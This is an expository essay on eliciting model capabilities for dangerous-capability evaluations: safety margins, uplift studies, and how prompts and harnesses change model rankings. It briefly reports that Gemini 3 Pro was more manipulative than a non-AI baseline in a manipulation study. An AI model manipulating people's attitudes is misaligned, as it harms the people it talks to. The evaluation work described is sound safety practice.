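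Several of METR's checks guard against scores that are too low, since a developer may prefer a result that requires no safeguards. Researchers may exclude or rerun faulty runs, but METR treats a significant drop in the total score from doing so as evidence of gaming. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Widely varying scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest a crash or an ambiguous instruction. If the development score is far above the test score, the setup may fit the development tasks too closely, and METR recommends also testing a version with less tuning.

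At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score, to test whether the evaluators put in enough effort.

METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it made them, it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave differently. The distinction between real and spurious failures is probably the weakest part of the recommendations, because a failure that looks fundamental may disappear when someone thinks of a better tool.

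### The AI Security Institute's protocol

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a checklist it uses to make its experiments more comparable. Researchers first choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study and check for leaks between development and test data. They then look for egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and try prompting techniques that might help, including asking for step-by-step reasoning.

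They also record the techniques that didn't work. This saves colleagues from repeating them and shows anyone judging a low score roughly how thorough the search was.

According to the institute, research has found that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If that holds for the task being tested, a test with the default prompt may greatly underestimate the performance an attacker could get from the model.

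The institute also uses elicitation to represent attackers who differ in their skill with models, knowledge of the subject and computing resources. An evaluator could report several scores for one model, perhaps using a plain prompt to represent a novice and an optimized group of agents to represent a well-funded team. Publishing all the scores would show what the most dangerous attackers could do with the model and how much of the danger depends on the attacker's skill.

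### How much effort is enough

Under OpenAI's standard, evaluations should approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model. OpenAI tests with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. If OpenAI were going to release a model's weights, the tests should also include fine-tuning, because attackers could then fine-tune the model themselves.

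How the evaluator describes the attacker therefore matters a lot. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns help for anyone with a basic technical background. Few such people would run a prompt optimizer for thousands of trials, but they could copy a prompt from someone who had. An evaluator who limits the search to what a novice would do alone assumes that good prompts won't spread.

Google reaches a similar standard. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe as naive on its own the argument that if Google's testers can't cause harm with a model, outsiders can't either. This is partly because a bad actor may put in much more effort. When they test safeguards, they compensate by giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. This is sensible, though it's hard to know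 how much extra effort such an advantage replaces.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to capability tests and concludes that they must be conservative. It makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research. Google doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence. This premise is fairly plausible for AI research, since Google's engineers have strong reasons to get the most out of the model. It's much less plausible for biological weapons, because attackers actually want to make them and evaluators don't.

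The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its appendix on elicitation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, requires developers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their risk scenarios and the way they expect people to use the model, including the tools it will have. Their techniques must also be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. When the attacker is unsophisticated, this requirement is stricter than matching the attacker's abilities.

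The Code doesn't say how many people, weeks or euros this takes, but it does give such figures for attackers who might try to steal a model's weights. It defines one group of them as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If developers reported the people, time and money they put into elicitation, outsiders could check whether that effort matched the attacker's. Most evaluations would probably fall well short of ten people working for months, and the developer would then have to justify a larger safety margin.

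The Code requires such a margin in any case. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, improvements in capability after the test and the chance that safeguards fail. Developers must also tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of the underlying rules starts on 2 August 2026.

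### What developers have reported

Published evaluations vary widely in how much detail they give about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports on their leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described at least some of their methods, such as tools, scaffolds, extra computation and versions of the model that don't refuse. The institute found no mention of elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Even OpenAI's report on GPT-5 listed some techniques without specifying which evaluations used them.

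The number of attempts has a large effect on the score. OpenAI reported whether GPT-5 solved a hacking puzzle in at least one of 12 attempts. If a model succeeds on 10% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 is 72%. The 72% figure is the right one for an attacker who can see which attempt worked and loses little from the failures. Anthropic reported the same kind of score, with five attempts, for long virology questions. A novice may not be able to tell which of five answers is correct, so that score is closer to what an expert would get.

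Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a decision from test results to safeguards. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests, but it completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and it kept safeguards in place as a precaution.

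Zero out of 13 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that could solve 20% of such challenges would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 21%. The result also counts only challenges solved "from start to finish", and a skilled attacker who can do the one step that defeats the model doesn't need a complete solution. Google itself treats the danger as a reduction in the cost of an attack, and partial help can reduce that cost.

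Its result for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a different problem, which is that Google changed the standard between models. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, and at first Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold, although it did better than the earlier model on some biology tests and about as well on a virology one. The revised framework focuses more directly on real-world harm and may well be better, but Gemini 3 Pro's result under it is no evidence that the newer model is less capable.

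When Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards. OpenAI followed the same principle when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under this rule, the developer needs an argument that the model is below the threshold, not just a lack of proof that it's above.

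Outsiders can't always check that argument. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on a later Google model, the company published only a brief summary of its risk tests, without the details behind the results.

### Working through a decision

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50% on a collection of hacking tasks. After a search, the optimized pipeline solves 41% of 200 held-out tasks. The standard error is √(0.41 × 0.59 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is:

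41 + 1.645 × 3.48 ≈ 46.7%

The evaluator can be fairly confident that this pipeline is below the threshold, but an attacker may find a better one. Adding 6 points for further elicitation brings the total to 52.7%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model is over the threshold.

Any allowance above 3.3 points would have this effect. Testing more tasks would leave room for a larger allowance. With the same 41% on 800 tasks, the upper limit would be 43.9%, and adding 6 points would give 49.9%, just under the threshold. But if the allowance were 9 points or more, no number of tasks would be enough, because adding it to even a perfectly measured 41% would give at least 50%.

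Adding an allowance to an upper limit is simple but crude, since it assumes that sampling error and further elicitation both turn out badly. A more careful evaluator could treat the gain from further elicitation as uncertain. Suppose the best guess is 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Combining this with the sampling error gives an estimate of 45% for what an attacker could reach, with a standard deviation of √(3.48² + 3²) ≈ 4.6 points. If both uncertainties are roughly normal, the chance that the true figure exceeds 50% is about 14%.

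Whether 14% is too high depends on the costs. A miss, meaning that the developer treats a dangerous model as safe, could contribute to a serious attack. A false alarm delays a release or adds safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users. Let *P* be the chance that the model is over the threshold. Treating it as over costs less on average when:

*P* × cost of a miss > (1 − *P*) × cost of a false alarm

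If a miss is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, this means acting whenever *P* is above 1/(1 + *R*). The table gives the resulting margin for the example. This margin covers both sampling error and further elicitation.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Act if *P* is above | Margin, in points | Score plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.0 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 7.9 | 48.9% |
| 9 | 10% | 9.9 | 50.9% |
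| 19 | 5% | 11.6 | 52.6% |
| 99 | 1% | 14.7 | 55.7% |

The developer should treat this model as over the threshold if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. The cruder method's total margin of 11.7 points corresponds to a ratio of about 20. So an evaluator who picks a 95% limit and a 6-point allowance has judged how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even without intending to.

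The ratio should differ between thresholds. A false alarm at OpenAI's "Critical" level could halt development, which is far more disruptive than adding safeguards to a release, though a miss there would probably be worse too. At one of Google's alert thresholds, a false alarm may lead only to a closer look, so a large margin is acceptable. But Google may also move an alert threshold if it decides that a model is still far from the critical level. Moving the threshold keeps the alert useful, but the practice would be easy to abuse if nobody outside Google could see the reasons.

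Companies have said little about how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The study scored only written commitments, so some companies may have clearer internal rules. Still, outsiders can't check whether a margin is large enough unless they know how much risk it's supposed to leave.

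The margin also applies to only one model. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. No reasonable allowance for better prompts would have covered a 49-point jump. OpenAI responded by planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach "High".

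### Estimating the allowance from a budget curve

The 4-point guess in the example has to come from somewhere. One source is a curve that shows how the held-out score rises with the search budget. Suppose the evaluator had stopped the search at four points and tested the best prompt each time:

| Scored runs | Held-out score | Gain from doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 31% | |
| 1,000 | 36% | 5 points |
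| 2,000 | 39% | 3 points |
| 4,000 | 41% | 2 points |

An attacker with eight times the evaluator's budget could double the evaluator's spending three times. If each doubling kept adding 2 points, the attacker would gain 6 points. If the gains kept shrinking by about 40% each time, the attacker would gain 2.4 points. An allowance of 4 points, give or take 3, is a reasonable summary of these two guesses.

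A curve like this needs held-out scores, because selection bias alone would make validation scores rise with the budget. Held-out scores are noisy, however. If two prompts' results differ on 20% of 200 tasks, the standard error of the gain is 3.2 points, which is larger than the two-point gain at the curve's last step. Repeating the search at each budget and using more tasks would both make the curve more reliable.

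The evaluator also shouldn't use the curve to decide when to stop the search or which prompt to keep, since that would bring back some selection bias.

A more serious limitation of a flat curve is that it describes only one method. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' optimizer barely improved Llama-3-8B's HotpotQA score until they allowed it to use worked examples, which added about ten points. A longer search for instructions alone might have produced a flat curve and missed that gain. It's therefore worth drawing separate curves for prompts alone, prompts with tools and fine-tuned versions to see how much the score rises from one to the next.

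Past evaluations can also help check the allowance. If a second team regularly beats the first team's score by 8 points, an allowance of 4 is too small, whatever the shape of the curve. METR's proposal to have another team try to improve the result would produce such comparisons, and the EU Code already requires the margin to reflect the accuracy of earlier assessments. Until evaluators have collected enough comparisons, most allowances will be informed guesses.

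### Measuring how much a model helps people cause harm

Even a perfectly estimated best-case score may overstate the risk from ordinary people. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people using the models did much worse than the models did alone. Would-be attackers may also leave out important details and fail to recognize good advice. A threshold based on the model's score could then require expensive safeguards long before most people could do anything dangerous with the model.

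Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety researchers should measure harmful capability uplift, meaning how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They recommend comparing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model. Their main measure is the ratio

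*U* = performance with the model / performance without it

A value of 1 means that the model makes no difference. For ethical reasons, participants work on safe proxy tasks, so researchers need evidence that performance on these tasks predicts performance on dangerous ones. This evidence is hard to get because nobody can run the dangerous tasks.

If a quarter of the participants succeed without the model, the ratio *U* can't exceed 4 even if everyone succeeds with it. That is below 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting. If nobody succeeds without the model and at least one person succeeds with it, *U* is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. But with 20 people in each group, a single success in the assisted group could easily be luck. Reporting both success rates alongside the ratio would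 prevent most misunderstandings.

Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a real effect worse than a false alarm, so they want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. If 5% of people succeed without the model, detecting a rise to 25% at the usual significance level requires roughly 75 to 80 people per group. If only 1% succeed without it, detecting a rise to 5% requires about 470 per group. They also object to treating a non-significant result as proof of safety. A small study can easily fail to find a significant uplift even when the true uplift is large, so researchers should test whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand.

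Developers have begun to use such experiments. In its decision on Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial. Novices in the trial worked on a biological task either with language models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes a study of harmful manipulation in which the participants were the targets. The study compared a model, with and without explicit steering, against a baseline without AI, and measured participants' attitudes and behavior afterwards. Google used this kind of study for Gemini 3 Pro, which was more manipulative than the non-AI baseline but showed no significant uplift over earlier models.

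Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people, which no prompt optimizer can do, but their results are still lower bounds on how much it could help. Participants work for a limited time and modest pay on a task they may not care about, while a determined attacker could spend months learning to use the model. A study that finds little uplift shows only that its participants got little help with the training and time they had.

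The average result can also be low even when a few users get dangerous help. Suppose one malicious user in 1,000 would find a prompt that gives real help with an attack. Among 50 malicious users, the chance that at least one finds it is about 5%. Among 3,000, it's about 95%, and that person may share the prompt. For a widely available model and an attack that could kill thousands, the best-case score is therefore more relevant than the average participant's result. The uplift experiment is more informative if there are few potential attackers, or if most of the difficulty lies in laboratory work that the model can't do.

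A skilled person can also get further with a model than the model gets alone. ChatBench participants were often more accurate with Llama-3.1-8b than the model was alone, sometimes because they supplied what it lacked. An experienced hacker could similarly help a model that gets stuck halfway through an attack. In that case, a low best-case score for the model alone would understate the risk, and only an experiment with skilled participants would show this.

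Running a large human study for every new model would take too long. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of earlier studies to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new human trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worryingly high. The benchmark scores would have to come from comparable elicitation efforts. Otherwise, a model could appear more dangerous only because the search for its prompts was better. The method would also require many good uplift studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing ones, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have problems such as small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

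## Comparing models to rank them or choose a product

An evaluator checks a risk threshold one model at a time, but ranking models or choosing a product means comparing several. A poor prompt that lowers every model's score by five points doesn't change their order. But prompts rarely lower every score equally, so part of the gap between two models can come from how well the prompt suits each of them.

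*Brittlebench* (2026) tested how easily rankings change when typos, quotation marks and similar disturbances are added to benchmark prompts. A single disturbance changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. Six models make 15 pairs, and a swap within any pair counts as a change, so this figure can be high even if most pairs keep their order. Still, the order of models with similar scores on a leaderboard may depend a good deal on the prompt.

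### Four ways to set up the comparison

| Design | Whom it serves | How it can be unfair |
|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | A leaderboard that needs a cheap, repeatable test, or a buyer who expects to switch models without rewriting anything | The prompt may suit one model's habits |
| Each model's best prompt, found with an equal budget | A company that will tune one prompt for its product | The optimizer may work better on some models, and "equal" depends on the unit |
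| Each vendor's chosen setup | A customer who will use the vendor's product as sold | Vendors spend different amounts of effort and may run rivals' models with less care |
| An average over many prompts | A platform whose users write their own prompts | Someone has to choose the prompts, and the average hides a good one that a buyer could use |

The design can decide the winner, as it did for models A and B, where A's lead depended on finding its best prompt.

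A shared prompt is inexpensive, but a better reason to use one is that it penalizes models that need a page of special instructions to do well. Such models are worse products for most people. According to Aali and colleagues, the designers of HELM, Stanford's public suite of language-model benchmarks, chose simple, generic prompts because they wanted developers to build models that don't require "model-specific incantations". But the penalty is irrelevant to a company willing to write those instructions.

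### What an equal budget has to equalize

To compare models at their best, an evaluator gives each one the same starting prompt, development set, optimizer and search budget. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), which compares optimizers, measures the budget in completed runs of the task on single examples. This is a sensible unit, since an "iteration" means something different in each optimizer. However, the researchers set the budget by running their own method to completion and using its count as the limit for the others.

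Giving each model the same number of runs can take very different amounts of money and time. In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, 10,000 calls with the original prompt would cost $1.69 on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and $16.77 on Muse Spark 1.2. If the calls were made one after another, they would take under two hours on Flash Lite and ten days on Muse Spark, which writes over 8,000 tokens per move. Equal runs are fairer for ranking models, because each model gets the same number of chances to improve. For a buyer, it is better to equalize money and time, because those are what the buyer will use.

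The same optimizer can also help one model and hurt another. BootstrapFewShot, which only adds worked examples to the prompt, raised Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. A comparison using only this optimizer would put Flash Lite nine points ahead of Luna. If each model keeps its best result, including the untuned prompt, Flash Lite leads Luna by 2.2 points and Muse Spark by 1.1. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the order of the three is uncertain. A fair search should keep the default prompt as a candidate and return it if no other prompt scores higher on the validation items.

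The model that writes the prompts is another possible source of bias. In the chess study, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the prompts for all eight models, and Flash Lite, from the same model family, gained the most. But Flash Lite gained nearly as much from BootstrapFewShot and a similar optimizer, neither of which uses a prompt writer, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result.

### The HELM and DSPy study

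Aali and colleagues wanted to know whether HELM's fixed prompts misrepresent the models on its leaderboard. They tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o3 Mini and the small open model Qwen3 4B, on seven benchmarks of general and medical questions. Each model faced five kinds of prompt:

1. HELM's own prompt, without examples or a request for reasoning.
2. The same instruction in DSPy's template, which labels the input and output fields.
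3. The template with an added field for step-by-step reasoning.
4. The reasoning template with worked examples that a random search had chosen.
5. The reasoning template with instructions and examples from MIPROv2.

Mean accuracy rose from 60.5% with HELM's prompt to 61.4% with the plain template, 66.2% when the template asked for reasoning, and 66.3% with optimization. Asking for reasoning therefore produced nearly all of the gain over the plain template, and optimization added only 0.1 percentage points on average.

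A separate test on MedCalc-Bench, where the model calculates medical values from a patient's notes, supports this. Aali and colleagues kept the instructions and examples fixed and switched reasoning on or off. GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without reasoning and 26.8% with it. Qwen3 4B rose from 8.7% to 21.7%. The standard deviation across its prompts also fell from 3.5 points to 1.0, which suggests that the rest of the prompt matters less once a model reasons.

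In the first version of the study, which covered four models, rankings changed on three of the seven benchmarks when each model was ranked by its best score. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with each model's best prompt. Each score has a 95% interval of about three points either way, so neither lead is secure. MedCalc-Bench is a more convincing example, although the final gap is smaller. o3 Mini led Claude by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt, and Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7% with the best prompts. A buyer would learn more from the 13-point gap shrinking to less than one point than from the change of order.

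This is probably because o3 Mini reasons by default. HELM's prompt made the other models answer immediately, while o3 Mini could still reason first. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini scored highest with the plain template, and every prompt that asked it to reason did slightly worse than HELM's. The shared prompt therefore limited some models much more than others.

Each model's best score is the highest it reached with five prompting methods, which may be below its limit. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali et al., 2025), the first version of the study, called the maximum a model could reach through changes to the prompt its "ceiling". The later abstract refers to prompt choice instead, which better describes a comparison of five methods. The study also picked the best of the five by their test scores. If the five were equally good and their errors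 had a correlation of 0.75, this would inflate the best score by about 0.8 points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and by about 1.5 on MedBullets, which has 308. Most of this inflation cancels when two models are compared, because it affects both, but not reliably enough to trust a one-point lead.

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. In the chess study, which used mostly 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark wrote long chains of reasoning with the default prompt, and neither showed a significant gain from any optimizer. All the models with significant gains gave very short answers or picked from a list of moves. This fits the idea that optimization helps less when a model already reasons, although GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave short answers too, without improving significantly.

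*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) tested six optimizers on five open models and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. The models ranked in the same order with every optimizer, from Gemma-4-31B first to Ministral-8B last, but the gaps between them varied. GPT-OSS-20B led Nemotron-3-Super by 0.5 points with one optimizer and 5.0 with another, a difference that could easily change a buyer's choice if Nemotron-3-Super were cheaper.

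### Tuning each model before ranking it

*Optimization before Evaluation*, presented in July 2025 by researchers from Stanford and the business-software company SAP, tested the comparison an application developer would want. The researchers ranked five leading models from 2024, which they did not name, on three public datasets and five of SAP's own. SAP's tasks included sorting requests to a digital assistant and extracting data from delivery notes. The researchers then optimized each model's instructions for each task and ranked the models again.

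They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation equals 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Its average over the eight datasets was 0.23. Five models make ten pairs, so this means that, leaving ties aside, about six pairs kept their order and four swapped on average. The researchers also optimized worked examples together with instructions, but only on the public datasets, where the average was 0.36.

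For someone who plans to tune prompts, a ranking with default prompts is probably not as close to useless as these figures suggest. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, tau was −0.11 even though the models were already very good and optimization hardly helped them. When scores are that close, tiny changes can reorder the whole ranking, and tau counts a swap between near-equals the same as a ten-point reversal. Rerunning the default prompts on new questions would also give a tau below 1, but the study didn't measure how far below, and it ran each optimization only once.

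A buyer cares more about whether first place changes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters took first place from a closed model after either kind of optimization. This result is surprising enough to need replication, but if it's correct, a buyer who skipped tuning would have missed what was probably a much cheaper model. The top score also rose on every dataset. Both results are good reasons to tune prompts for the finalists before choosing between them, but they don't justify doing so for every model on a public leaderboard, where most readers won't have the optimized prompts.

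### Letting developers choose their own prompts

Some leaderboards, such as MTEB, let developers supply the prompts for their own models. MTEB is the best-known benchmark for embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. Many recent embedding models also accept a short instruction about the task.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six such models on 11 tasks. They had language models write about 40 sensible prompts for each task and checked them by hand. They then simulated a developer who reports results from the best prompt for each task while every competitor uses the default. In this simulation, bge-large rose from fifth place to third. If the developer could also give every competitor its worst prompts, any of the six models could come first, including the one that ranked last with the default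 prompts.

The worst-prompt case is an upper bound on manipulation, since nobody controls rivals' entries on a public leaderboard. A biased write-up could come closer to it. The rise to third place needs no bad intent at all, because a developer may simply report whichever prompt worked best during development. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that most models' official scores were above the median for their prompts, as one would expect if this were happening. (They also note that their own prompts may not match what users write, so the defaults could simply be better.)

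Some of bge-large's rise is probably luck, because the simulation appears to choose the best prompts by the same scores it uses for the ranking. With about 40 candidates per task, the selection bias could be considerable. But a real developer who chose prompts by their test scores would benefit from the same luck. The study covers only English tasks and models of up to 0.6 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

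A leaderboard could fix much of the problem by having every developer choose prompts on a public development set and then scoring all entries on hidden items. Developers with more money could still test more prompts, so the leaderboard would also need a budget limit or at least a column showing what each developer spent.

### Vendors' setups, from Gemini to Astra

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra and compared its score of 90.0% on MMLU with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The two scores came from different methods, and when both models were tested the same way, the leader depended on the method. GPT-4's 86.4% came from answering each question after seeing five worked examples, and Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% that way. For its 90.0%, Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of reasoning for each question and gave the majority answer if enough of them agreed, or its single most likely answer otherwise.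 GPT-4 scored 87.3% with this second method.

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, replied within a week. Its researchers reported 90.1% for GPT-4, using an elaborate pipeline that selected examples for the prompt and took a vote over several answers. By then, the scores depended as much on the effort each company had put into the test as on the models, and few customers would have paid for dozens of answers to each question.

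A recent case involved a larger difference in scores, but the evaluators handled it better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness (another name for a scaffold). With a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. ARC Prize uses the first score to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the second to show what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it. It now publishes both scores with clear labels.

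OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra at 99.9%, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's harness. The other two scores match those *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported when Opus 5 came out. With the standard harness, Astra would still be well ahead of both models, but its lead over Opus 5 would be 32 points instead of 70.

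The rest of the launch page shows how many such choices one table can contain:

- The scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any setting for how long the model may reason.
- On the coding test FrontierCode, Astra received an extra message about good coding practice, similar to one in OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI says it didn't optimize the message for the test, and Claude Fable 5 still scored slightly higher.
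- On the hacking test ExploitGym, the two OpenAI models ran without the usual six-hour limit. The scores listed for Claude Fable came from Claude Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards.
- On a newer hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns, but 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's improvement over Sol therefore looks larger than it is.

OpenAI deserves credit for stating all this, including the footnote that weakens its own comparison, but a reader who looks only at the table will miss it. The effort setting probably matters most to ordinary customers, because those who pay for the low setting shouldn't expect the scores in the launch table. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Astra 57 points on its general index at the highest effort and 43 at the lowest. Its page on the model's costs lists an average of $6.24 per index task at the highest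 effort and $1.42 at the lowest.

A product's score can also depend on how its refusals are counted, as Anthropic's launches show. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, but when Fable's safety classifier detects a risky request, an older model takes over. R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Mythos and 84.3% for Fable on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.0% for the next version on the same benchmark, with older models taking over after refusals. The score falls to 79.0% if every task that needed this fallback is counted as a failure. That lower score is closer to what Fable did alone, but the 85.0% is the right one for a customer who will use the same fallback.

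Laboratories with different setups can still reach the same conclusions. On a test of scientific work, Anthropic's score for Fable 5 is 24.7%, according to the blog of the software vendor Vellum, and OpenAI's launch table lists 21.4%. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports 29.0% and OpenAI reports 30.0%. Both differences are smaller than the standard error of around four points, so the two laboratories' scores are consistent.

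### How much the harness changes a ranking

Agents work through many steps, so the harness can affect their scores more than the wording of a single prompt does. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four general-purpose harnesses, and ran Claude and GPT in their vendors' own harnesses as well. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the two strongest models solved the following numbers:

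| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| Vendor's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |

The table gives good evidence that the gap between GPT and Claude depends on the harness, but weak evidence that Claude is better in any harness. If the results are treated as independent, the difference between two scores on 63 tasks has a standard error of about nine points. GPT's 30-point lead in PI is far too large to be explained by sampling error alone, while Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands could easily be luck.

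Judging from the researchers' logs, PI suited GPT because GPT usually set its own time limits on commands. PI doesn't set one by default, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, which hurt Kimi K3 because it often sent the same faulty command several times.

A vendor's own harness wasn't always the best for its model. Claude did best in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT never did best in Codex. Paying more didn't guarantee a better result. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT solved 60% of tasks in PI at $4.66 each and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 each.

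Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that most studies of this kind run each combination once and never check how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed about the same share. On a larger set of easier tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons.

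They also found real exceptions. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, and with another model it scored 14 points above one of them. These results can be reconciled with those of Li and colleagues, who used other harnesses and mostly harder tasks. Probably most harness changes have little effect on the pass rate and a few have a large effect. A single run on a few dozen tasks can't show which changes have the large effect. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

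The choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated the effects of both across many benchmarks and found that the range between models was about five times the range between harnesses. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 ranked in the same order in three harness settings. But buyers rarely choose between the best and worst models, and when two candidates are close, the harness can matter as much as the model.

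*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) sensibly recommends that anyone evaluating the underlying model test it in several harnesses and report how much the conclusions change. For those deploying a particular combination of model and harness, it recommends testing that combination as a unit. Estimates of ranking stability across harnesses vary by benchmark. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between harnesses, the study found 0.85 for a scientific coding benchmark and 0.15 for a web browsing benchmark, both with wide intervals.

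### A procedure for buyers

A buyer can combine these designs, using the cheap ones to shorten the list and the expensive ones to choose from it:

1. Collect several hundred tasks from real use, with their messy wording, and label them. Keep at least half for the final test.
2. Use public scores to choose four or five candidates. Check the effort setting and the harness behind each score.
3. Run the candidates with a plain prompt and, for models that don't already reason, with a request for step-by-step reasoning. Use the harness and effort setting you expect to pay for.
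4. Tune the best two or three, spending the same amount on each. Keep the plain prompt as a candidate.
5. Score the plain and tuned prompts once on the tasks you kept. Repeat at least one run unchanged to see how far its score moves by itself.
6. Add up the costs over the period you expect to use the model.

The first step takes the most work and is the easiest to skip. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its own test after public scores stopped matching developers' opinions of new models. One task in the test is a pasted error report with the word "fix". The article promotes an Anthropic model that did well on the test, but Cursor's method would work for any buyer.

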